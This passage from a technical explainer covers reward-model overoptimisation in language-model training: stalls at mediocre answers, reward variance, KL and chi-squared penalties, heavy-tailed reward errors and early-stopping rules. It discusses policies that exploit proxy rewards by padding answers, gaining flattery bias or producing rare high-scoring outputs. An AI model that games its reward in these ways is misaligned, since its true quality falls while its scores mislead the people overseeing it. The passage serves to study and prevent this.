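Researchers could estimate how output quality varies with the proxy score before optimising, by having people grade a sample of outputs at each score level. They would need many samples to learn about the top scores, where the damage usually begins. The estimate would also apply only to selecting among the reference policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning can change the relation between score and quality, because a policy may learn to reach the same score with worse outputs, such as by padding an answer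 where the reference policy would have added information.

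## Why does training sometimes stall at a mediocre solution?

Training can fail even when the reward ranks the best output first. If the policy rarely produces that output, it may converge on a mediocre one that it already produces often, and its score stops rising.

### How a common output beats a better one

A language model gives each option a number called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Suppose, for simplicity, that each complete answer has its own logit. Raising one answer's logit slightly makes that answer more likely and takes probability from the others in proportion to their size. The effect on the average reward is proportional to

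probability × (reward − average reward)

Policy-gradient training changes each answer's logit at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. A rare answer's logit therefore moves slowly even if the answer is excellent.

Take three possible answers with an average reward of 0.31:

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
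|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.0069 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.1450 |
| Worthless | 0.49 | 0 | −0.31 | −0.1519 |

The mediocre answer's logit rises 21 times as fast as the best one's. Since probabilities depend on relative logits, the best answer soon becomes less likely even though its own logit is rising. Here is roughly what happens with a step size of 0.1 and exact averages instead of samples:

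| Updates | Best | Mediocre | Worthless | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50% | 49% | 0.31 |
| 120 | 0.6% | 90% | 9% | 0.55 |
| 600 | 0.3% | 98% | 1.7% | 0.59 |
| 3,900 | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.60 |
| 14,800 | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 0.80 |

The best answer's probability starts growing at about update 3,900, but the average reward stays between 0.59 and 0.61 for more than 13,000 updates, so anyone watching the run would probably conclude that it had finished. After this plateau, the policy shifts to the best answer within a few hundred updates. By contrast, best-of-n with 300 samples from the original policy would find the best answer 95% of the time.

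The worthless answer causes the trap by pulling the average reward down to 0.31, which puts the mediocre answer's 0.6 above average. Without the worthless answer, the average would be 0.608, and the mediocre answer's logit would fall from the start. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. In their example, the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with 94% of its probability on the worst option. The policy needs over 7,000 updates to escape the area near a suboptimal option. A simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) spent about 8 million updates near a suboptimal option.

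Mei and Osband propose giving less weight to updates from rare, below-average options. They prove that this helps when every option has its own logit, but give a counterexample in which situations share parameters, as in any neural network. Even so, a small network that classified handwritten digits recovered faster with their method.

### When a wrong score helps

If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of 0, the best answer reaches 50% after about 720 updates, roughly 20 times sooner than with the correct reward.

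Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use this effect to classify reward errors by what they do to training:

| Error | Effect on training | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | Harmful | The policy can learn to produce the bad output |
| A common bad output gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can stall on it |
| An output gets a wrong score that is below the policy's initial average | Usually harmless | The output attracts no probability |
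| An output the policy almost never produces gets a wrong score | Harmless | Its low probability keeps its effect small |
| A common mediocre output gets a low score | Helpful | The policy doesn't stall on it |

The third kind of error does harm, however, if the underrated output is the best one. The guarantee for the fourth kind covers only short training runs, because the probability required of the output shrinks exponentially with training time.

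The main theorem compares training on the true reward with training on a copy altered to give the mediocre output the lowest score. Let p be the best output's initial probability. With the true reward, the time needed to get close to the best output grows at least as fast as p to the power −14/13. With the altered reward, it grows no faster than 1/p. The difference can therefore be arbitrarily large if p is small enough.

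The proof shows that the policy becomes almost certain to produce the mediocre output before the probability of the best output starts to recover. By then, nearly all of the policy's outputs earn the same reward, so it has little left to learn from.

The guarantee is weaker than "arbitrarily large" suggests, because the ratio of the two bounds grows only as p to the power −1/13. Making the best output a million times rarer raises the ratio by a factor of about three. The guarantee also holds only under narrow conditions. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, p must be below about one in a million, and the bad outputs must have between 4% and 8% of the probability.

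However, the effect doesn't depend on those conditions. Shang and colleagues ran small simulations with the same rewards, giving the best output an initial probability of 5%, 10% or 15% and the mediocre one 50%. The policy still concentrated on the mediocre output first, and stalled for longer when the best output started rarer. When they scored the mediocre output at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. Training on samples instead of exact averages gave similar results.

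The theorem also assumes that learning one output doesn't directly affect the logits of the others. In a language model, a mediocre answer and a better one may share most of their words, so learning the first can make the second more likely. Shang and colleagues show that if the two are similar enough, the policy may reach the best output only if it also gets credit for the mediocre one. If the updates for the two outputs change the network in opposite directions, the delay gets worse and can be permanent.

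Rewarding partial success can stall training at a mediocre solution. In experiments with the language model Qwen3-1.7B, each answer had to follow two formatting instructions. One reward gave half a point for each instruction, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the half points could lead the model to learn only the easy one. The stricter reward could teach both, but in the main experiment it did so in only about half of the runs. In the rest, the model learned neither, because it too rarely produced a fully correct answer to learn from. Whether to give partial credit therefore depends on whether the model can find full solutions without it.

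### When the scores are too close together

A policy can also stall at the very beginning, if the reward model gives similar scores to everything it currently writes. As with the invented 120-word answers, every advantage is then close to zero. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the gradient for a prompt is at most

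6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output in tokens and γ measures how strongly the network's weights affect its logits. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the gradient can vanish even when all the answers are bad.

They looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, and found many in three of them. In one, NarrativeQA, the model had to answer questions about a passage, but it often continued the text instead. Reinforcement learning alone reached a reward of only 0.12 on test questions. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and an entropy bonus (a reward for varied output) did not fix this. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.54. On the training questions, they got 96% of the benefit with 1% of the examples and 40% of the fine-tuning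 steps.

Poor exploration, where a model can't learn from good answers because it never samples them, does not fully explain the failure. The researchers built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the gradient exactly, without sampling, and training still stalled on the affected inputs. Their language models were small, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

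*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later extended the argument to reward models. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give the likely ones nearly equal scores. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward to the power −1/3. Other things being equal, if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the same improvement takes at least ten times as long.

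In their main experiment, they trained the language model Pythia-2.8B against several reward models on the same scale, with ArmoRM, a larger reward model, as the gold model. They made one perfectly accurate reward model, with a variance of 0.11, by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. It improved the policy much more slowly than a reward model that ranked only 66% of the policy's own answers correctly but had a variance of 0.63. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on ArmoRM.

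Across the six reward models, the correlation between variance and true improvement after one pass was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy was negative, but this is partly an artefact, because the researchers deliberately built a perfectly accurate model that produces slow improvement. Accuracy and variance together predicted improvement best, at 0.94. The imperfect models' advantage was temporary, since with longer training true quality levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell.

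High variance at the start doesn't guarantee fast training either. In the three-answer example, the initial variance is 0.094 with the correct reward and only 0.010 with the mistaken reward that scores the mediocre answer at 0. Training with the correct reward is still far slower, because its variance drops to about 0.001 once the policy has settled on the mediocre answer. Shang and colleagues make the same point about their theorem.

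The best reward model also depends on the policy. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 public reward models. This table shows the gain in true reward, again measured by ArmoRM, for three of the language models and four of the reward models:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 86.4% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
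| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 85.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| internlm2-1_8b-reward | 82.8% | 0.22 | −1.95 | 0.28 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the 13 reward models, produced the second-best results for the larger Llama model. The third reward model in the table produced the best results of all for OLMo but badly degraded the smaller Llama model. That drop is too large to be a stall, which would have left quality roughly unchanged.

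Shang and colleagues also tried a modified accuracy score that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Nobody can yet reliably pick the best reward model for a policy without training the policy on it.

### Telling the two failures apart

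A training log usually records the reward model's average score, the spread of scores among answers to the same prompt, and the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are. Distinguishing stalling from overoptimisation also requires an independent measure of quality.

| Measurement | Stalled | Overoptimised |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | Flat | Usually still rising |
| Independent measure of quality | Flat | Falling |
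| Spread of scores for the same prompt | Near zero | Above zero while the score is rising |
| Entropy | Often low | Can be low or high |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of failed training runs, describes two kinds of collapse in which the spread of scores goes to zero. In one, entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05 and the answers become identical. In the other, all the answers to a prompt earn the same score. For example, if a model solves a problem 1% of the time and generates answers in groups of eight, 92% of the groups contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing from them. The remedy for this second kind is to change the prompts or draw more samples.

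Entropy alone is a poor guide to whether training has stalled. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports that small models trained to shop, search and carry out household tasks in simulation often became more random as their reward levelled off. A policy can also lose entropy because it has found good answers. *Long-MDR* (2026) therefore treats a fall in entropy as a failure only if the fall lasts and the reward stops rising at the same time.

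Even a flat score with no spread can mean either that the policy has stalled or that it has fully exploited the reward. The invented policy that wrote 2,000-word answers would show this pattern once it reached the length limit. One check is to use the reward model to score answers that people consider better than the policy's. If they score higher than the policy's answers, the policy has stalled. If they score lower, the reward model is wrong and further optimisation won't help.

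### Why the cures conflict

Long-MDR widens a stalled policy's search by going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse and continuing training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. It doesn't use the stronger bonus from the start, because the policy already explores plenty early in training and extra randomness can interfere with learning from new successes.

Another option is to loosen PPO's limit on how much an answer's probability can grow in each update. The usual limit is a factor of 1.2, so an answer with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 in one round, but one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. *What Broke & Why* recommends raising the limit to 1.28. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) instead adjusts the rewards to increase their variance.

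All of these changes make it easier for the policy to reach high-scoring outputs that it rarely produced before. A learned reward is least reliable on those outputs, so the changes can also speed up overoptimisation. Restraining the policy can instead make the mediocre solution the target. With a KL penalty of weight 0.2 in the three-answer example, the ideal policy would give the mediocre answer 84% of the probability and the best one only 12%.

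Supervised fine-tuning avoids some of this conflict, because people choose the examples and the policy doesn't have to search for them. But too much of it makes the policy's outputs less varied. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), entropy before reinforcement learning was 0.227 nats after one pass through the examples and 0.120 after nearly six, and reinforcement learning then widened the gap between the two.

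Whether exploration is worth the risk depends largely on whether anyone will check what it finds. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) applies this idea to reward-model training. Several reward models may fit the same comparisons about equally well, so the method adds a term to the training objective that chooses between them partly by how high a score the best policy could get under each. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the sign of this term depends on the data. If raters keep labelling the policy's new answers, the method favours more optimistic reward models, since the labels will reveal any overestimates. It favours more pessimistic ones if the data are fixed.

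## Does a penalty for moving away from the starting model help?

Stiennon and colleagues penalised drift from the starting model to keep outputs close to those their reward model was trained on. Designers who use this penalty train the policy to maximise

average reward − w × KL divergence from the reference policy

where w is the weight of the penalty. The larger w is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point.

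### What the penalised policy looks like

The policy that maximises this objective is the ideal policy from which DPO starts. It reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward divided by w:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/w) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Moving a tiny amount of probability from output A to output B changes the average reward in proportion to r(B) − r(A). It changes the penalty in proportion to w times the difference between log(π/π_ref) at B and at A. No such move can improve the best policy, so r(y) − w·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every output. Solving for π(y) gives the exponential formula.

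The exponential makes the choice of w important. If one output scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 when w is 1, and about 22,000 when w is 0.1.

Take the invented example of answer length again. The reward model gives 0.02 points per word, true quality peaks at 200 words, and the reference policy's answers average 120 words with a standard deviation of 30. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential moves its centre but doesn't change its width. Here the average length rises by 0.02 × 30²/w, or 18/w words:

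| Penalty weight | Average length in words | KL divergence in nats | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 120 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 156 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 210 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 18 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 1,920 | 1,800 | 38.4 | 0.6 |

A penalty weight between 0.1 and 0.2 works best, and a weight of 0.01 hardly restrains the policy. The proxy score rises all the way down the table, so it doesn't indicate which weight is best.

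### A penalty that acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues used the penalty in one experiment, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. They trained with several penalty weights and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence. All the runs followed the same curve as a run without a penalty, so the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. A heavier penalty made the score level off sooner, which was similar to stopping an unpenalised run early.

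At a given KL divergence, penalised runs reached a higher proxy score, presumably because the penalty discouraged changes that increased KL divergence without raising that score. The gold score stayed the same, so the extra proxy score was all error.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). Their runs without the penalty still used PPO, which limits each update and so slows the drift from the starting model. They don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

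A penalty can still make a large difference when nobody stops the run in time. *Correlated Proxies* reports a language-model experiment in which the starting policy had a gold score of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The penalty therefore prevented a loss of about seven points, but the gain over the starting policy was less than half a point.

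A penalty that is too light only delays the decline. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the gold score peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 nats and then fell. With a weight of 0.001, it collapsed. The peak came at about ten times the divergence that OpenAI reported for its summarisation runs, so a KL limit that is safe in one project may not be safe in another.

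### Rare outputs with enormous errors

Even a well-chosen penalty weight may fail if the reward model makes a few extremely large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the sum of an output's true value and an error, and examines how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

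Suppose that, under the reference policy, errors above t occur with probability 1/t². Errors above 10,000 then have a probability of one in a hundred million. Now let the policy produce such outputs 0.1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. The KL divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.0105 nats

The proxy score rises by at least 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 points, while the penalty with w = 1 is about 0.01. If the errors are independent of true value, outputs with very large errors are no better than average, so true quality doesn't improve.

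Larger errors can raise the proxy score by the same amount with even less KL divergence. Errors above a million have a probability of one in a trillion. Producing them 0.001% of the time also adds at least 10 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed error, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy score while its KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero.

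This isn't possible when errors follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is one point, shifting their average by 10 points requires a divergence of 10²/2 = 50 nats from the starting model. Using a few extreme outputs instead requires far more, because an error of 10,000 standard deviations is so rare that producing it 0.1% of the time would take about 50,000 nats.

Penalising a different measure of distance would not entirely remove the problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider an optimiser that has no KL penalty and keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to its original level as the threshold rises.

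### When light-tailed errors are harmless

The penalty works much better if errors are independent of true value and large errors become rare as quickly as in a bell curve. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp((value + error)/w), which equals exp(value/w) × exp(error/w). Because error and true value are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true value, so true value rises as much as it would with a perfect reward model and the same penalty weight w. Some of the policy's KL divergence comes from favouring outputs with high error, but this doesn't reduce true value.

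Kwa and colleagues conclude that, if true value has no upper limit, it grows without limit as the penalty weight w approaches zero. They state this for all light-tailed errors, which is slightly too general. For example, errors that exceed t with probability exp(−t) are light-tailed, but when w is below 1, the policy can always do better by concentrating on still larger errors, so no best policy exists.

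The conclusion also seems to contradict the experiments in which true quality falls. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that real errors depend on true value. They give an example in which true value follows a standard bell curve. The reward model scores outputs exactly when their true value is below −1 or above 1, but adds noise with a variance of 4 to the rest. Its errors average zero at every level of true value. Yet the very highest scores go almost entirely to ordinary outputs with lucky errors, and the best outputs lose out. As selection gets stronger, the average true value approaches 1, whereas independent noise with the same variance would let it grow without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among ordinary outputs, those with a true value near 1 need the least luck.)

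### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked at two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They could measure only the scores, not the errors, because they had no true values to compare the scores with, but light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors.

Researchers generated 16,000 short texts with the chat model Llama 7B-chat and scored them with the Starling reward model. The scores looked roughly like a bell curve, as did the smaller reward model's scores for sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous, but random tokens poorly represent what a trained policy writes.

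A sample of 16,000 provides little information about outputs that occur once in a million times, so the researchers also used a search method that changes tokens step by step to raise the score. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output, but was very unlikely, with a log-probability of about −1,340. Using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by 0.019 points. (The paper gives 0.026, which doesn't match its formula.) Ordinary selection for high scores would raise the average far more at the same KL divergence.

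The theorem's main condition therefore doesn't seem to hold for these two models, although a better search might find larger errors. Even where it holds, training may never sample the extreme outputs. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that the policies in their theorem are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may produce a policy outside that family.

Developers can also limit the reward. If no score can exceed 10 points above the average, producing extreme outputs 0.1% of the time adds at most 0.01 points to the average. A limit is sensible for a reward model, but less sensible when the goal itself has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the limit.

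### A stricter penalty

KL divergence is weak against rare outputs because it uses the logarithm of π/π_ref. When an output becomes 1,000 times as likely, the logarithm is only 6.9. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ² = (average of π/π_ref over outputs from π) − 1

In the example where errors above t have probability 1/t², both ways of gaining 10 points have a chi-squared divergence of about 100, so moving to rarer outputs no longer reduces the divergence needed for the same gain.

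Chi-squared divergence also limits how much a policy can exploit the reward model's errors. The policy's average error minus the reference policy's average error equals the average, over the reference policy's outputs, of

(π/π_ref − 1) × (error − average error)

This is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the errors, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. So if the reward model is accurate on the reference policy's outputs, its errors can't inflate the score by much unless χ² is large.

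This protection requires errors with a finite standard deviation, and a tail of 1/t² is the borderline case. The penalty therefore also fails when the tail is heavy enough. If errors above t had a probability of 1/t^1.5, for example, gaining 10 points from errors above 10,000 would need a χ² of only 1, and gaining them from errors above a million would need only 0.1.

*Correlated Proxies* builds a guarantee on the same divergence. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. If gains are in standard deviations of each reward, then

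true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The guarantee assumes that the reference policy could produce any output the trained policy produces. A language model technically meets this condition, since it gives every token some probability. But if the reference policy almost never writes a particular answer and the trained policy often does, χ² is enormous and the formula guarantees nothing.

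Best-of-n shows how conservative the formula is. Its chi-squared divergence is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or roughly n/2, if no output turns up twice. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy scores are normally distributed. Best-of-10 then has a χ² of 4.3 and a proxy gain of 1.54, so the formula guarantees a true gain of about 0.4. Just above n = 20, it no longer guarantees any gain, because it has to cover the worst case. If the two rewards are jointly normal, the true gain is 0.8 times the proxy gain and keeps rising with n.

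### Does the stricter penalty work better?

The same paper compares the penalties in a language-model task and several simulations. The table shows median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best weight. In the second column, an agent gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and a hand-written proxy overemphasises the cost of insulin.

| | Language model, learned reward | Insulin control, fixed reward (thousands) |
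|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Same as above | −47.6 |

For the language model, having a penalty mattered far more than which one was used. The chi-squared penalty's advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the spread among the KL runs, although the chi-squared runs varied less. The researchers picked the best weights using the true reward, which designers don't have in practice. They also found that a model trained directly against the gold model could exploit it, so even the gold scores are not fully reliable.

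The insulin results show a different weakness. If an agent gives slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stay close to the starting policy's, so a penalty on actions stays small even as patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. The method in the last row penalises changes in both the agent's actions and the situations it reaches. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, but they can differ greatly for an agent that uses tools over many steps.

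Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply chi-squared divergence to DPO, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. They replace log(π/π_ref) in DPO's loss with

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)

The first term produces the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce some probabilities to exactly zero, which invalidates the derivation of DPO. With the combined penalty, the ideal policy can raise an output's probability much less than with a KL penalty alone. If rewards span a range ten times as large as w, the KL penalty allows an output to become up to 22,000 times as likely as under the starting model, while the combined penalty limits the increase to less than 11 times.

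Their guarantee is roughly that the trained policy will do nearly as well as any policy whose outputs the reference policy produces often enough, so the comparisons don't have to cover every possible policy. The amount of data needed to match a policy that always gives the best answer is inversely proportional to how often the reference policy gives that answer. If that rate is 0.01% instead of 1%, training needs 100 times as much data. Plain DPO has no comparable protection, because its known guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy it could learn.

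Huang, Zhan and colleagues' result depends on the strong assumptions that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, that the reference policy wrote the answers that raters compared, and that the network can represent the ideal policy. The error bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 5 this is about 22,000, so the result shows how error depends on coverage, but a developer can't use it to work out how many comparisons to buy. The best weight for the penalty also depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance.

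### Penalising only unfamiliar outputs

All these penalties measure distance from the reference policy, but the reward model's reliability depends on the data it was trained on. A policy can move far from the reference and still give answers similar to that data, or move only slightly and give answers that are not. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, therefore penalise only outputs that look unlike the reward model's training data.

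Their reward model has two outputs. One is the usual score, and the other predicts which token would come next in the answers it trained on. If this prediction gives a token no probability, the token is unsupported. The method assigns the lowest possible value to an unsupported token and leaves the values of all other tokens alone. (A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so any real system needs a cutoff.)

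Dai and colleagues tested whether this distinction predicts where the reward model is less reliable. They compared the reward model's preferences with those of a gold model on answers from their training runs. The two models agreed 75.9% of the time when the answers contained only supported tokens, but only 58.1% of the time when they contained unsupported ones. Answers with unsupported tokens also became more common as training continued.

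They then trained Alpaca-7B, a language model, against reward models of three sizes. The gold score kept rising with the new method, while most of the alternatives overoptimised. Runs with an ordinary KL penalty lost gold score at KL divergences where the new method did not overoptimise.

This approach relies on the reward model being trustworthy wherever it has data. It can't correct a bias in how the reward model scores familiar outputs, such as a preference for flattery. Dai and colleagues note that it may also work poorly when the prompts themselves are unfamiliar.

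Ono and colleagues later tested the penalty while developing a rival method. The table shows how often a gold model rated each policy's answer above a human-written one. Dr.GRPO is a common variant of GRPO.

| Model and task | Before training | Dr.GRPO | Behaviour-supported method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% |
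| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% |

The method improved the two smaller models' summaries but held back the larger models, perhaps because their reward models were good enough that the restriction mostly blocked useful changes. On general instructions it did slightly better than Dr.GRPO, but both left the models worse than before training. The last four results for the behaviour-supported method come from single runs, so the small differences mean little.

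### Why some recent recipes drop the penalty

Training recipes published since 2025 disagree about the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for training language models, and *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, both leave it out. DAPO checks each output against a known answer, which leaves fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward does, so the main reason for the penalty is weaker. A penalty could also discourage useful reasoning that the starting model rarely produces.

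Removing the penalty can make little difference to a reasoning model's accuracy. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) tested this on the small model Qwen3-1.7B. GRPO's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. With the paper's own reward, which produced shorter answers, removing the penalty changed accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3%.

Other developers keep the penalty for the traditional reasons. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assisting peer review, gives the penalty a weight of 0.1 to prevent overoptimisation. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for studying catalysts, uses a penalty to prevent degraded language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs". These reasons still hold even though other recipes work on mathematics without a penalty.

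Some recipes keep the penalty but change the policy from which it measures distance. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training runs that periodically replace this reference policy to keep training stable and preserve variety. The penalty restarts from zero after each replacement, so it no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

The controlled GRPO experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalise the policy for moving away from the one that generated the latest batch. Without the penalty, GRPO's errors increased during training when the reward came only at the end of a task. Like PPO's limit, this penalty restricts each update but doesn't keep the policy near the starting model.

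Two recipes with the same penalty weight may still apply different penalties. Standard GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so the same weight has a different effect than in a system that uses raw scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also explains that standard systems subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it directly to the training loss.

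GRPO's estimate of the penalty can also be wrong. GRPO samples tokens from a slightly older policy but doesn't correct for this when estimating the KL divergence, as *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out. If the older policy gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the current policy gives it 0.2, the token should count twice in the estimate, but GRPO counts it once.

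## Can training be stopped at the right moment?

A KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping a run early, so designers could drop the penalty and stop early instead. The best point to stop is when true quality peaks, but that point is hard to identify because a training log normally contains only the proxy score, which keeps rising past the peak. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had a gold model.

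KL divergence doesn't show where the peak is either, because the peak's position varies widely between projects. The rule that ties the KL budget to the amount of preference data depends on a number that nobody knows for a real dataset.

The obvious method is to have people rate fresh outputs at intervals and stop training when the ratings fall. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this simple but expensive in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Suppose a policy's answers win about half of their comparisons with a fixed set of answers. People would have to make about 5,000 comparisons at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) for a two-percentage-point fall in that win rate to be twice its standard error.

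Stopping training early helps only if quality rises before it falls, so it can't remove a bias that acts from the first update, such as a reward for flattery.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that needs no measurements of true quality during training. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each pair of situation and action. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners represent policies that never choose at random.

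A reward is also a list of numbers, one for each action in each situation, so it defines a direction in the same space. Expected reward rises fastest when the policy moves in that direction. The angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree, ignoring any part of either reward that no policy can affect. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

In an invented example with two dimensions, a chatbot receives factual questions and requests for advice equally often. Let x be the share of factual answers that cite a source, and y the share of advice that includes a warning. Every policy is then a point in a square. The reward model's score is 2x + y, but the warnings are clutter, so the true reward is 2x − y. The angle between the two rewards is 53°.

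Training starts in the middle of the square and takes the steepest route up the proxy, so x grows twice as fast as y:

| Stage | Sources (x) | Warnings (y) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Edge of the square | 100% | 75% | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

At first, training adds both sources and warnings, and the benefit of more sources outweighs the harm of more warnings. Once every factual answer has a source, only the warnings increase. The reward model's error about warnings is the same throughout, so true reward can fall without any unfamiliar outputs.

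The same happens in larger problems. If the angle between the rewards is below 90° and training starts inside the polytope, true reward rises until the path meets a boundary. The path turns there and may turn again at later boundaries, and true reward can start to fall at any of these turns. The proxy reward also rises less per unit of movement as the path turns away from the proxy's direction.

### How often does true reward fall?

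Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, branching trees and sets of randomly connected situations. In each world, they drew two random rewards. They used one as the true reward and mixed it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They then computed the policy for each proxy at increasing strengths of optimisation.

True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 experiments. The fall tended to be larger and start earlier when the proxy was further from the true reward. The number of situations made no significant difference.

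The 19.3% depends on how the researchers drew and mixed the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for reward models trained on human judgements. But the result shows that the rise and fall can happen without language models, neural networks or noisy data.

### The stopping rule

Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The rule is to stop as soon as the next step's proxy gain, divided by the distance it moves the policy, is less than sin θ times the size of the proxy reward. In symbols, stop at policy i when

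(J(i+1) − J(i)) / ‖η(i+1) − η(i)‖ < sin θ × ‖R‖

where J is the expected proxy reward, η is the policy's list of frequencies and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward's list of numbers, again without the part that no policy can affect. (The paper's pseudocode prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

The reasoning takes three steps:

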